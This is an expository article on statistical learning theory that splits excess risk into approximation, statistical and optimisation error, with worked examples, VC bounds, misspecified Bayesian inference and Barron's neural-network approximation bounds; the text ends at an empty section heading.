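# Approximation, optimisation and statistical error: how the excess risk of a learned model is decomposed, and what expressivity limits

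## Risk, excess risk and the three sources of error

In statistical learning theory, the excess risk of a learned model is the amount by which its average error exceeds that of the best possible predictor. It is the exact sum of three errors. Approximation error arises when the model's family of functions contains no good enough predictor, statistical error when the function that best fits a finite sample is not the best in the family, and optimisation error when training stops before it reaches the function that best fits the sample. Separating these errors helps show whether a model needs a different design, more data or more training. The theory began with Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis's work on pattern recognition in Moscow in the 1960s.

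The data are pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y is the outcome to predict, drawn independently from a fixed but unknown probability distribution. A loss is a number that measures how bad a single prediction is. For numerical outcomes, the usual loss is the squared difference between prediction and outcome. For labels, it is often 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of a predictor f, written R(f), is its expected loss over the distribution. Computing the risk requires knowing the distribution, so learning methods instead use the empirical risk, which is the average loss on the n training examples.

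For each input, the Bayes predictor f* gives the answer with the lowest expected loss. Under squared loss, that answer is the mean of y given x. The risk of this predictor, the Bayes risk R(f*), is usually above zero because the inputs rarely determine the outcome. In *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the example of guessing from height whether a person is male or female. If 60 per cent of people 1.70 metres tall are men, even the best rule misclassifies the other 40 per cent.

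A learning method searches only a hypothesis class F, the set of functions a model can represent with different parameter settings, such as all straight lines or all functions that a neural network of a given shape can compute. The best-in-class predictor f_F is the member of F with the lowest risk. An empirical risk minimiser (ERM) is a member with the lowest empirical risk. Brown and Ali (2024) point out in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation* that several ERMs can tie on the training sample and still differ in risk. A training run may also fail to reach any ERM, so f_out denotes the predictor it returns.

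The decomposition takes one line. Start from the excess risk R(f_out) − R(f*), then subtract and add R(f_ERM), and do the same with R(f_F):

R(f_out) − R(f*) = [R(f_out) − R(f_ERM)] + [R(f_ERM) − R(f_F)] + [R(f_F) − R(f*)]

The brackets hold, in order, the optimisation error, the statistical error and the approximation error. Vapnik and Chervonenkis's split had no optimisation term; Bottou and Bousquet added it in 2007 in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*. The identity uses only arithmetic, so it holds for any loss, distribution and class, provided the risks are finite and the minimisers exist. If F has no best member because its functions approach a limit outside F, the infimum of their risks replaces R(f_F).

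The approximation error, R(f_F) − R(f*), depends only on the population and the class, so neither data nor training can lower it while F stays fixed. The statistical error depends on the class and the sample. The optimisation error depends mainly on the algorithm and when it stops, but the class also matters. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) notes that a larger class can need more computation for the same accuracy, so it can raise the optimisation error on a fixed budget. The approximation and statistical errors are never negative, but the optimisation error can be, because an ERM minimises the empirical risk rather than the population risk, and a run that stops early sometimes finds a function with lower population risk.

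### A straight line fitted to a curve

Let x be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and let y be x² plus independent noise with mean 0 and variance 0.01. The loss is squared error. The Bayes predictor is x², and the Bayes risk is the noise variance, 0.01. The class F of straight lines a + bx is misspecified, meaning that it does not contain the Bayes predictor.

The best line has a slope equal to the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x. Both are 1/12, so the slope is 1. The line passes through the point given by the two means, (1/2, 1/3), so its intercept is −1/6 and f_F(x) = x − 1/6. This line is 1/6 too low at both ends of the interval and 1/12 too high in the middle. The approximation error is the mean of the squared gap, (x² − x + 1/6)², which is 1/180, or about 0.0056.

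The ERM here is the least-squares line. When the class contains the true function, the expected statistical error of least squares is close to σ²d/n for large samples, where σ² is the noise variance and d the number of coefficients. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (Mourtada, 2019) gives the precise conditions. With two coefficients, the error would be 0.02/n. But the class here does not contain the true function, which adds to the error. A sample that happens to have many points near the ends of the interval lifts the fitted line, so the curvature acts like extra noise. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) splits the sampling variance of least squares into these two parts, one from noise and one from nonlinearity combined with random inputs.

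The statistical error follows from the standard variance formula for a wrong model, which *Misspecified regressions with mixed regressors* (2026) restates. In this example, the formula averages the squared deviations from the best line, each multiplied by a weight of 1 + 12(x − 1/2)², and divides the result by n. Points near the ends therefore count for more. The weight averages 2, so the noise variance of 0.01 contributes 0.02. The squared gap between curve and line, multiplied by the same weight, averages 1/70. The statistical error is therefore (0.02 + 1/70)/n, or about 0.034/n. This is a large-sample figure, good at a hundred examples but unreliable at five.

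Suppose training stops with the ERM's slope but an intercept 0.05 away from the ERM's. Every prediction shifts by 0.05, which adds about 0.05² = 0.0025 to the risk on average over samples, though on any one sample the shift may partly cancel the sampling error or add to it. With 100 examples, the excess risk is then 0.0056 + 0.0003 + 0.0025 = 0.0084. Using a hundred times as much data reduces it to 0.0081. Also finishing the training brings it down to 0.0056, which is approximation error that more data or training can't reduce.

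Adding x² as a feature alongside x gives the model a third coefficient and removes the floor. The class now consists of all functions a + bx + cx², which includes the Bayes predictor, so the approximation error is zero. The statistical error is about 0.03/n. The table compares the two classes when training runs to completion.

| Class | Examples | Approximation error | Statistical error | Excess risk | Risk |
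|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 100 | 0.0056 | 0.00034 | 0.0059 | 0.0159 |
| Straight lines | 10,000 | 0.0056 | 0.0000034 | 0.0056 | 0.0156 |
| With x² added | 100 | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0103 |
| With x² added | 10,000 | 0 | 0.000003 | 0.000003 | 0.0100 |

With the right class, a hundred examples leave about eighteen times less excess risk than ten thousand examples with the wrong class. An analyst with real data cannot see these columns. A test set gives only an estimate of the total risk, 0.0156, without separating the 0.01 of noise from the 0.0056 of misfit. Error that levels off as the sample grows suggests a floor. To find out how much of the floor comes from the class, the analyst has to try another class, look for a pattern in the residuals, or know the noise level from another source.

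### Why the minimiser needs a uniform guarantee

A formula gives the statistical error for the straight line, but for most classes the theory has only bounds. These start from a single function f, fixed before any data are seen. Its empirical risk is an average of n independent losses. If the losses lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality says that the probability that this average differs from R(f) by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). The inequality does not apply directly to the ERM, because the ERM is chosen using the same data on which its empirical risk is computed.

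*Alexey Chervonenkis's Bibliography* (Gammerman and Vovk, 2015) describes an early result by Vapnik and Chervonenkis for rules that make no mistakes on the training set. A rule with risk above κ labels all n training examples correctly with probability at most (1 − κ)^n. With N candidate rules, the probability that at least one rule with risk above κ makes no mistakes is at most N(1 − κ)^n, so about (ln N − ln η)/κ examples are enough to keep this probability below η. For a thousand rules, κ = 1 per cent and η = 5 per cent, this is roughly 990 examples.

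Some distinguished colleagues thought the factor N was unnecessary, because what holds for every rule must hold for the one the algorithm picks. Chervonenkis argued about this with a professor, Yakov Khurgin, in the summer of 1965. He said that the chance that a random Muscovite has syphilis is tiny, but it is much higher in a Moscow venereal clinic, and searching for the best rule is like visiting the clinic. The term "uniform convergence" first came up in this argument.

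In an example from von Luxburg and Schölkopf, points are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, with the label −1 below one half and +1 above. A rule memorises the training labels and answers +1 everywhere else. Its empirical risk is zero, so it is an ERM over the class of all functions, but it is wrong on half of all new points however large the sample. This class has no approximation error, so the identity assigns the ERM's entire excess risk of 1/2 to statistical error.

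A guarantee that covers the whole class at once rules this out. Suppose that on the sample at hand the empirical risk, R_emp, and the true risk differ by at most ε for every function in F. Then

R(f_ERM) ≤ R_emp(f_ERM) + ε ≤ R_emp(f_F) + ε ≤ R(f_F) + 2ε.

The outer two steps follow from applying the guarantee to the ERM and to the best-in-class predictor. The middle step holds because no member of F has a lower empirical risk than the ERM. So the statistical error is at most 2ε. Uniform convergence means that, for any ε above zero, the probability that empirical and true risk differ by more than ε anywhere in the class goes to zero as the sample grows. According to Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, this condition is necessary and sufficient for the ERM's risk to approach that of the best-in-class predictor.

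For a finite class the guarantee is easy to get. If F has m members, the probability that at least one of them misses by ε or more is at most the sum of the m separate probabilities, 2m·exp(−2nε²). Set this equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solve:

ε = √( ln(2m/δ) / (2n) )

With a thousand functions, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.023 and the statistical error is at most 0.046. With a million functions, this bound rises only to 0.059, because it depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm. Halving the bound requires four times as many examples.

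There are infinitely many straight lines, so a bound that counts functions is no use for them. Vapnik and Chervonenkis counted patterns of answers instead. On n points, a class of yes-or-no rules can produce at most 2^n different patterns, and often it produces far fewer. The largest number of points on which the class can produce every pattern is now called its VC dimension. For linear rules with k inputs it is k + 1. If the dimension is finite, the number of patterns grows no faster than a power of n, so its product with a factor that shrinks exponentially in n goes to zero. The bound has the same form as before, 2·N(2n)·exp(−nε²/4), where N(2n) is the largest number of patterns on 2n points.

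Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) gave the proofs of results they had drafted in 1966 and announced in a three-page note in 1968. Bottou's *In hindsight* (2013) credits uniform convergence with splitting arguments about learning into three parts: how well the model can approximate, how well the induction principle estimates, and how the algorithm computes.

Because these bounds hold for every distribution, they are often loose. For the straight line, a hundred times more data cuts the statistical error a hundredfold, while a square-root bound shrinks only tenfold. Bottou and Bousquet call the square-root rate pessimistic in many important cases and list conditions under which faster rates hold.

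Work on bounds has also changed how the errors are defined. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses quantities that are easier to control in a proof. Its statistical error is the largest gap between risk and empirical risk over the class, and its optimisation error is how far training falls short of minimising the empirical risk. With these definitions, the sum of the approximation error, the optimisation error and twice the statistical error is an upper bound on the excess risk and may not equal it.

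### Trading approximation error against statistical error

Enlarging a class can only lower R(f_F) or leave it unchanged. A larger class also contains more functions that could fit the sample well by chance, so the bound on the statistical error rises. This is Vapnik and Chervonenkis's trade-off between approximation error and statistical error.

This holds for the bounds, but for the actual errors it is a strong tendency, and the running example is an exception. Adding x² lowered the statistical error slightly, from 0.034/n to 0.03/n, because the curvature stopped acting as noise. If the noise variance had been above 1/70, estimating the third coefficient would have added more statistical error than fitting the curvature removed.

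Polynomials of degree nine have ten coefficients, and their approximation error is still zero. Mourtada proves a lower bound of σ²d/(n − d + 1) on the excess risk, which is 0.0091 for 20 examples. The straight line's excess risk at 20 examples is lower, roughly 0.0073, even though the line cannot represent the curve. By 10,000 examples the order has long since reversed, with an excess risk of about 0.00001 for the polynomials and still 0.0056 for the line.

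Structural risk minimisation, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis set out in a 1974 book, is a procedure for choosing the size of the class. It takes a series of classes, each containing the one before, and finds the ERM in each. It then selects the class with the smallest sum of empirical risk and a confidence term that grows with the VC dimension. For neural networks, Vapnik suggests building the series by adding hidden units, relaxing a limit on the size of the weights, or blurring the input less and less.

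He also reports a test on handwritten and printed digits from US mail. A five-layer network trained simply to minimise the empirical risk misclassified 5.1 per cent of the test digits. With the same architecture, the error rate was 4.1 per cent using a special form of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 3.95 per cent using smoothing. People get about 2.5 per cent wrong. The test set had 2,007 digits, so weight decay led to about twenty fewer errors, which is encouraging for the principle but too small a difference to measure its benefit precisely.

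The class can also grow with the sample. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf state a theorem under which the ERM's risk converges to the Bayes risk itself if the approximation error of the growing classes goes to zero and their VC dimension times log n, divided by n, also goes to zero. A VC dimension that grows like the square root of n meets the second condition, but one that grows in proportion to n does not. This does not contradict the floor in the straight-line example, because the extra data lower the approximation error only by allowing a larger class.

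### Two meanings of "irreducible"

In the straight-line example, an error of 0.0156 remains once more data stop helping. This error is the sum of the Bayes risk and the approximation error. A richer model class can reduce the approximation error. The Bayes risk is called irreducible because no model can go below it with the same inputs, but more informative inputs can reduce it.

The Bayes risk depends on which inputs are available. Suppose the noise in y is the sum of an unmeasured quantity z, with variance 0.006, and a remainder with variance 0.004, both independent of x. Once z is measured, the best predictor becomes x² + z and the Bayes risk drops from 0.01 to 0.004. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate the same point in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* with two groups of points that overlap when described by one feature but separate cleanly when a second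 is added. The approximation error, by contrast, depends on the hypothesis class, and enlarging the class can reduce it without new measurements.

A neighbouring literature divides uncertainty into aleatoric, due to chance, and epistemic, due to ignorance, and commonly treats only the epistemic kind as reducible. *JUCAL* (2026) gives the working rule that more samples reduce epistemic uncertainty, and more features per sample reduce aleatoric uncertainty, at least on average. In a single case, a new feature can increase aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a sale that looked hopeless may have an even chance once the location turns out to be a Park Avenue penthouse. The straight line's approximation error of 1/180 fits the rule badly, because Hüllermeier and Waegeman count a poor choice of class as epistemic, yet no number of samples will reduce this error. Confusingly, their "approximation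 uncertainty" concerns the gap between the learned predictor and the best in class, which comes under statistical error here.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) rejects reducibility as the criterion for classifying uncertainty, and cites earlier work which holds that the source of an uncertainty and whether it can be reduced are separate questions. For excess risk, the practical approach is to ask which of the sample, the model class and the inputs are allowed to change.

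"Adding a feature" can mean enlarging the model class or giving the model new information. The feature x² is computed from an input the model already has. Adding it enlarges the class and removes the approximation error of 1/180, but leaves the Bayes risk at 0.01. The feature z is a new measurement. Adding it to the straight-line model as another linear term lowers the Bayes risk to 0.004, but leaves the approximation error at 1/180.

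## 1966 to 1994: targets outside the class, and how fast larger classes approach them

A straight line comes fairly close to x², but on some targets a linear class does little or no better than guessing. The standard example is exclusive-or, where two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are each 0 or 1, and the outcome y is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made limits of this kind famous in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, named after an early neural network that outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise.

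Suppose the four input pairs are equally likely. A perceptron with weights w₁ and w₂ and offset b outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0 and 0 otherwise. To correctly output 0 on (0, 0) and (1, 1), it needs b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. To correctly output 1 on (1, 0) and (0, 1), it needs w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. The two sums contradict each other, so every perceptron gets at least one pair wrong. The rule "output 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 1/2" is wrong only on (1, 1), so the best-in-class risk is 1/4. The inputs determine the outcome, so the Bayes risk is zero and the whole 1/4 is approximation error.

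Under squared loss, the best linear function a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ is the constant 1/2. Whether x₁ is 0 or 1, y is 1 half the time, so x₁ has zero covariance with y, and so does x₂. Both slopes are therefore zero, and the intercept is the mean of y. The constant is off by 1/2 on every pair, so its risk is 1/4. This equals the risk of the best linear classifier under zero-one loss, but that classifier gets only one of the four pairs wrong. Turning the constant 1/2 into a yes-or-no answer gives the same answer for all four pairs and gets two wrong.

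No weights have a risk below 1/4, and a larger data set or a better optimiser only changes which weights training returns. In a small sample, the training error can be misleadingly low. With ten examples, about 22 per cent of samples lack at least one of the four pairs, and a perceptron can fit any labels on the remaining pairs with zero training error, although its risk is still at least 1/4. More data only raise the training error towards 1/4. Longer training doesn't help either, because the classic perceptron rule adjusts the weights after every mistake, and any weights get at least one of the four pairs wrong, so the adjustments never stop.

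Adding the product x₁x₂ as a feature enlarges the class to include the target, because x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ equals y. A hidden layer with two threshold units also works. One unit outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, the other outputs 1 when both are, and the network subtracts the second output from the first. Minsky and Papert proved a more general result about parity, which is whether an odd number of inputs are 1. A perceptron that weights fixed features can compute parity only if at least one feature depends on all the inputs. With three inputs, products of pairs are therefore no longer enough.

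### Where learning ends up when the class is wrong

With unlimited data, a learner that minimises its average loss over a well-behaved class approaches the best member of that class. For models that output probabilities, statisticians describe this member with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Let p*(y|x) be the true probability of outcome y given x, and p(y|x) the probability that the model assigns. The usual loss for such a model is the log-loss, −ln p(y|x). The divergence from the truth P* to the model P is

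D(P*‖P) = E[ln p*(y|x) − ln p(y|x)],

with the expectation taken over the true distribution. This is the excess risk of P under log-loss. It is zero if the model is exactly right and positive otherwise. The member of a class with the smallest divergence is the Kullback–Leibler projection of the truth onto the class. It is the best-in-class predictor for log-loss, and its divergence is the approximation error.

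Logistic regression models the log-odds of y as a linear function of the inputs. When the target is exclusive-or, the projection onto this class has all weights equal to zero and gives every outcome a probability of 1/2. Its divergence from the target is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, which equals one bit per example. Even a model fitted to a billion examples would give each outcome a probability of about 1/2.

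Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable, so it is empirical risk minimisation with log-loss. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, the econometrician Halbert White (1982) examined what happens when no parameters give the true distribution. The estimate still converges to a well-defined limit, which may not equal the quantity the analyst wanted. White also showed that the standard significance tests become invalid, and he provided versions that remain valid and tests for misspecification.

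For linear regression with Gaussian noise of variance s², the log-risk of a function f is R(f)/(2s²) + ½ ln(2πs²), where R is the risk under squared loss. For any fixed s², the function with the lowest squared-error risk also has the lowest log-risk. For a given f, the log-risk is lowest when s² = R(f). The straight line fitted to x² would therefore have an estimated noise variance near 0.0156, of which only 0.01 is noise. This estimate correctly gives the line's mean squared error, but it counts the line's misfit as random noise.

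Bayesian learning weights all the members of the class instead of picking one. It starts with prior weights, multiplies each by the probability that the member gave to the data, and rescales the results into a posterior. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a set of parameter values, which he called the asymptotic carrier. This set contains only the true value if the model is correct, but it may contain several values if the model is wrong, and the posterior may then never settle on one of them.

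Suppose, for example, that a coin is fair, but the class contains only two hypotheses, a probability of heads of 1/4 and one of 3/4. Both have a divergence of 0.144 from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 3/4 by three, and each tail divides them by three. After 10,000 tosses the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, so the odds are around 3¹⁰⁰, or 5 × 10⁴⁷, to one. The odds favour 3/4 when heads lead and 1/4 when tails lead, and the lead keeps changing for ever. Most of the time the posterior puts almost all its probability on one false hypothesis, though its predictions are about as good as either hypothesis allows.

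Ties like this are unusual. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions under which the posterior converges to a single point even though the model is wrong, and found that exponential models, a large family that includes the normal and the binomial, behave well under mild assumptions. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the theory to models with infinitely many parameters and showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates near the members that minimise the divergence. The rate depends on the size of the class and on how much prior weight lies near those members.

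### A regression in which Bayesian updating misses the best member

Those conditions are stricter than the ones for correct models, and an ordinary linear regression can violate them. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, used models that predict y as a linear function of p inputs plus Gaussian noise with the same variance everywhere. Their prior was spread over models with p from 0 to 50. Only four inputs affected y, each with a coefficient of 0.1. Each example had a one-half chance of being "easy", with all inputs and the outcome exactly zero. Otherwise the inputs were random and the noise had a variance of 1/20, so the average noise variance was 1/40.

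The class contains the true regression function, so the approximation error under squared loss is zero. Only the assumption of constant noise is wrong. The projection is the model with four inputs, the right coefficients and a variance of 1/40. Over 30 runs, the posterior favoured models with far too many inputs, predicted badly under squared loss and understated its own errors, even though the easy points lie exactly on the function to be learned and ought to be harmless. When the noise was constant, the same method did very well.

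The posterior did recover with very large samples, but it needed more data when the models went up to 100 inputs than when they stopped at 50. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that with an unlimited list of models it would never recover. They have not proved this, although Grünwald and John Langford earlier proved a similar failure for a more artificial classification problem.

This happens because a Bayesian prediction is an average over the posterior, and an average of normal distributions with constant variance need not have constant variance. At the easy points all inputs are zero, so the slopes have no effect, the distributions nearly agree and their average is narrow. Elsewhere they disagree and the average is wider. The averaged prediction therefore resembles the real noise better than any single distribution can, and it has a lower log-loss than the projection. Bayesian updating favours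 models whose averaged predictions have had a low log-loss, so it favours the large models that make this possible, even though the individual functions in the average are poor.

Grünwald and van Ommen call this effect hypercompression. In one run, after about 90 examples, the average led the best single member by a margin that would have had a probability below e⁻³⁰, or about one in ten trillion, if the model and prior had been right. The effect can't occur in a convex class of distributions, where every average of members is itself a member.

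Their remedy reduces the influence of the data by raising the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1, called the learning rate, before multiplying it by the prior. Setting η = 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating, while η = 0 leaves the posterior equal to the prior. In this regression, a small enough positive η restores convergence to the projection but slows learning by a constant factor.

The right η depends on the unknown true distribution, so their SafeBayes algorithm estimates it. It tries a grid of values from 1 down to 2⁻⁸. For each value, it goes through the data in order, computes the posterior from the examples so far, and records the log-loss that a single member drawn at random from that posterior is expected to have on the next example. It then picks the η with the lowest total. Because it scores members individually, averaging their predictions does not improve the score, and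 a posterior scores well only if most of its weight is on members that predict well.

SafeBayes needed about twice as many examples to reach a given risk as it did with constant noise. A good method could hardly do better, because half the points carry almost no information. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did slightly worse than ordinary updating. In a longer version of the work, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) note that for ridge regression with a fixed noise variance, SafeBayes is very similar to choosing the penalty by cross-validation with squared error. Cross-validation with log-loss doesn't work in that setting, so an analyst who cares about squared error would do well to validate on it.

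Grünwald and van Ommen deliberately chose a hard example, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The problem persists on a smaller scale when the easy points lie elsewhere and have a little noise. Grünwald and van Ommen also cite later work in which SafeBayes clearly beat ordinary updating on several real data sets. In their supplementary material, they acknowledge that SafeBayes cannot handle some misspecification problems. In the decomposition, the harm from a wrong model need not appear in the approximation error. Under squared loss, that error was zero in this experiment, and the entire excess risk was the gap between the learned function and the best in class.

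### Universal approximation and the order of its quantifiers

Even a learner that does find the best member can only be as good as that member. For exclusive-or, two hidden units were enough. Around 1990 several mathematicians asked what networks with one hidden layer can represent if the number of units is free. Such a network computes

f_m(x) = c₀ + c₁φ(a₁·x + b₁) + … + c_mφ(a_m·x + b_m),

where m is the number of hidden units, each a_k is a list of weights on the inputs, and φ is a fixed activation function. A common choice is a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that levels off on both sides.

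Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved that for every continuous function f on the unit cube and every ε > 0, some choice of m and weights makes the network f_m differ from f by less than ε at every point of the cube. Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White published an independent proof in the same year. In 1993 Moshe Leshno and colleagues showed that, for continuous activations, this approximation property holds exactly when the activation is not a polynomial.

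If φ is a polynomial of degree two, every unit computes a polynomial of degree at most two, and so does any sum of units. No number of these units can therefore approximate x³ to arbitrary accuracy. A single unit can still be enough for some targets. For example, (x₁ − x₂)² computes exclusive-or exactly.

These theorems guarantee less than their name suggests. For each accuracy ε, some m is large enough, but that m depends on both ε and the target. The networks with a given m form one fixed class, and its approximation error is usually above zero.

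Suppose there is a single input, uniform between 0 and 1, and φ is a step that jumps from 0 to 1. A network with m units is then a staircase with at most m jumps and m + 1 flat pieces. If the target is y = x, the best staircase has equal pieces and a mean squared error of 1/(12(m + 1)²), which is 0.00083 for nine units and 0.0000083 for ninety-nine. Adding units can bring the error below any positive tolerance, but never to zero. If the target is instead a continuous function that swings between 0 and 1 a thousand times and spends nearly all of the interval at one value or the other, nine jumps can follow only a few of the swings. The error then stays close to 1/4, which is what the constant 1/2 achieves. No single m is therefore enough to meet a given small tolerance for every continuous function.

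The class containing networks of all sizes has zero approximation error for a continuous target, but a network from it can memorise the sample. Choosing a size for a given sample requires knowing how fast the approximation error falls as m grows. Jiao and colleagues point out that the classical theorems give no rates.

### Barron's bound

The statistician Andrew Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, gave a rate for targets that do not oscillate too much. A Fourier transform writes a function f as a combination of waves, with amplitude f̂(ω) at frequency ω. Barron multiplied the size of each amplitude by the size of its frequency and added up the results:

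C = ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω.

If C is finite, then for every m there is a network with m sigmoid units whose mean squared error, over any distribution of inputs in a ball of radius r, is at most (2rC)²/m. A note added in proof improves this to (rC)²/m. Doubling the number of units halves the bound, whatever the number of inputs.

For a single wave, cos(ω·x), C is the length of ω. If that length is 10 and the ball has radius 1, the bound is 100/m, so 10,000 units are enough for a squared error of 0.01. Always predicting zero gives a squared error of roughly 1/2 on such a wave, so the bound is useful only when m exceeds about 200.

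Barron's proof first shows that a target with finite C is, up to a constant, an average of infinitely many sigmoid units, none larger than about rC. If m of these units are drawn independently from the right distribution, the expected squared deviation of their mean from the target is at most (rC)²/m. At least one set of m units must have an error no larger than this expected value, and the mean of that set is a network with m units. The exponent does not depend on the number of inputs, because the variance of an average of independent draws falls as 1/m in any dimension.

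Barron compares this with older methods that fix the basis functions in advance, such as polynomials up to a given degree, and fit only the coefficients c_k. For any choice of m fixed functions of d inputs on the unit cube, he proves that some target with Fourier moment at most C has a root-mean-square error of at least

κ(C/d)·m^(−1/d),

where κ is a universal constant. The squared error therefore falls no faster than m^(−2/d) in the worst case. With 20 inputs, reducing this lower bound tenfold takes ten billion times as many terms. For adjustable units, a tenfold reduction of Barron's upper bound takes ten times as many.

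The argument starts with 2m waves that, as functions, are mutually orthogonal and have unit length. The combinations of m fixed functions form a space of at most m dimensions, so the squared lengths of the waves' projections onto that space add up to at most m, an average of at most 1/2 per wave. At least one wave therefore has half or more of its squared length outside the space. In many dimensions there are enough low-frequency waves that this wave can have a large amplitude without exceeding C. A network avoids the problem because its units can be adjusted to match whichever wave the target contains.

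Barron proves a value of only about 0.005 for κ, so the lower bound describes long-run growth and hardly restricts the error of a small expansion. It also leaves little doubt that adjustable units have an advantage on this class when there are three or more inputs, since 2/d is then below 1.

The number of inputs, d, can still matter because C can depend on it, as Barron discusses. For many functions that depend only on the distance from a centre, and for many products of one-variable functions, C grows exponentially with d, and so does the number of units the bound requires. C grows more slowly for other functions, such as adding or comparing two binary integers, where it is at most a constant times the square of the number of digits.

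The requirement that C be finite also becomes stricter as the number of inputs, d, grows. It is sufficient that all partial derivatives up to order s are square-integrable, where s is the first whole number above 1 + d/2. With 20 inputs, s is twelve. Barron notes that traditional expansions reach comparable rates for functions with about d/2 derivatives, but the number of terms they need is exponential in d. With 20 inputs, even two terms per input make 2²⁰ terms, or about a million. Much of the network's advantage is therefore that it needs fewer parameters. Later work on deep networks gives rates for other kinds of target.

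Barron's theorem establishes that a good network exists, but not how to find it. A lemma by Lee Jones shows that units can be added one at a time without losing the 1/m rate, which avoids searching over all the weights together. Each step still requires a search for a good unit, and Barron wrote in 1993 that no algorithm was known that provably produces accurate estimates for this class in time polynomial in the number of inputs.

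### The best network size for a given sample

A bound on the approximation error makes it possible to calculate how large a network should be. Barron (1994), in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, added the statistical side. White had shown in 1990 that the total error of a fitted network goes to zero if the sample and the network both grow suitably, and Barron found a rate. With n examples, d inputs and m hidden units, the expected squared distance between the fitted network and the true regression function is at most of order

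C²/m + (md/n)·ln n.

The first term bounds the approximation error and the second the statistical error. Barron assumes that the inputs lie between −1 and 1, that the outcomes lie in a known interval, and that the network minimises the empirical squared error exactly, so there is no optimisation error.

The statistical term comes from counting networks. A network with m units has m(d + 2) + 1 parameters, which Barron restricts to a fine grid to make the class finite. The logarithm of the number of networks on the grid is roughly the number of parameters times ln n, and dividing it by n gives the statistical term. For a general loss, the bound for a finite class contains the square root of such a ratio, but squared loss with bounded outcomes allows the faster rate, without the square root. Daniel McCaffrey and Ronald Gallant later extended the result, removing the need for a grid.

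To find the best size, treat m as a continuous number and set the constants hidden in "of order" to 1. The derivative of the sum with respect to m is

−C²/m² + (d/n)·ln n.

It is zero when m² = C²n/(d ln n), so the best size is

m = C·√(n/(d ln n)).

Substituting this back makes each term equal to C·√(d ln n/n), so the minimum of the bound is twice that amount.

With C = 1, ten inputs and 10,000 examples, ln n is 9.21 and (d/n)·ln n is 0.00921, so the best size is 1/√0.00921, or about 10 units. With a million examples, it is about 85 units. The table gives the two terms at these sizes and at sizes well below and above them.

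| Examples | Hidden units | Approximation term | Statistical term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.018 | 0.518 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.100 | 0.092 | 0.192 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.020 | 0.461 | 0.481 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| 1,000,000 | 85 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.024 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.002 | 0.069 | 0.071 |

If the network stays at ten units, a hundred times more data only about halves the sum, from 0.192 to 0.101, and further data cannot bring it below 0.1. If the network instead grows to 85 units, the sum falls about eightfold. The best network size grows a little more slowly than the square root of the sample size, so the number of examples per parameter rises from about 80 to nearly 1,000.

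These figures are useful for comparing sizes but not for predicting errors, because the real constants are larger than 1. One of the leading factors that Barron quotes for the total is 2.5, which alone would raise 0.192 to 0.48. If the outcomes lie between 0 and 1, a constant guess of 1/2 never has a squared error above 0.25, so the guarantee at 10,000 examples is worse than the one for a constant guess. Finding the best size for an actual sample would still require trying several sizes on held-out data.

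The rate is the more durable result. Apart from the logarithm, the bound falls as 1/√n for any number of inputs, so four times as much data halves it. For the traditional class of functions of d inputs with s bounded derivatives, the best possible rate is n^(−2s/(2s + d)). With two derivatives and 20 inputs, the exponent is 1/6, and halving the error takes 64 times as much data. With twelve derivatives and the same 20 inputs, the exponent would be 24/44, slightly better than Barron's 1/2. The two rates apply to different sets of targets, so the comparison doesn't show that networks beat the best possible rate.

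The formula for the best size contains C, which is unknown in advance. Barron therefore chooses the size from the data, using a method closely related to structural risk minimisation. Its penalty is proportional to the length of a code that specifies the network's weights and size, divided by n. The resulting error has the same order as if C had been known. The method resembles Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length principle, which is to choose the model that gives the shortest description of the data.

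Researchers have since used Barron's two terms to diagnose trained models. Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, cite his 1994 paper for the split and extend it to 169 image models. Each model learns features from unlabelled images, and a linear classifier then learns from the features of labelled images. The approximation error was negligible across these models, and the largest error in recent ones came from training the linear classifier on a finite sample.

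Dubois and colleagues estimated the approximation error as the training error of a network with the same architecture, trained directly on the labels. This estimate is reasonable when the sample is large relative to the class. But a network large enough to memorise its training images would give an estimate near zero, whatever the true approximation error.

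## 1992 to 2024: bias and variance compared with approximation and statistical error

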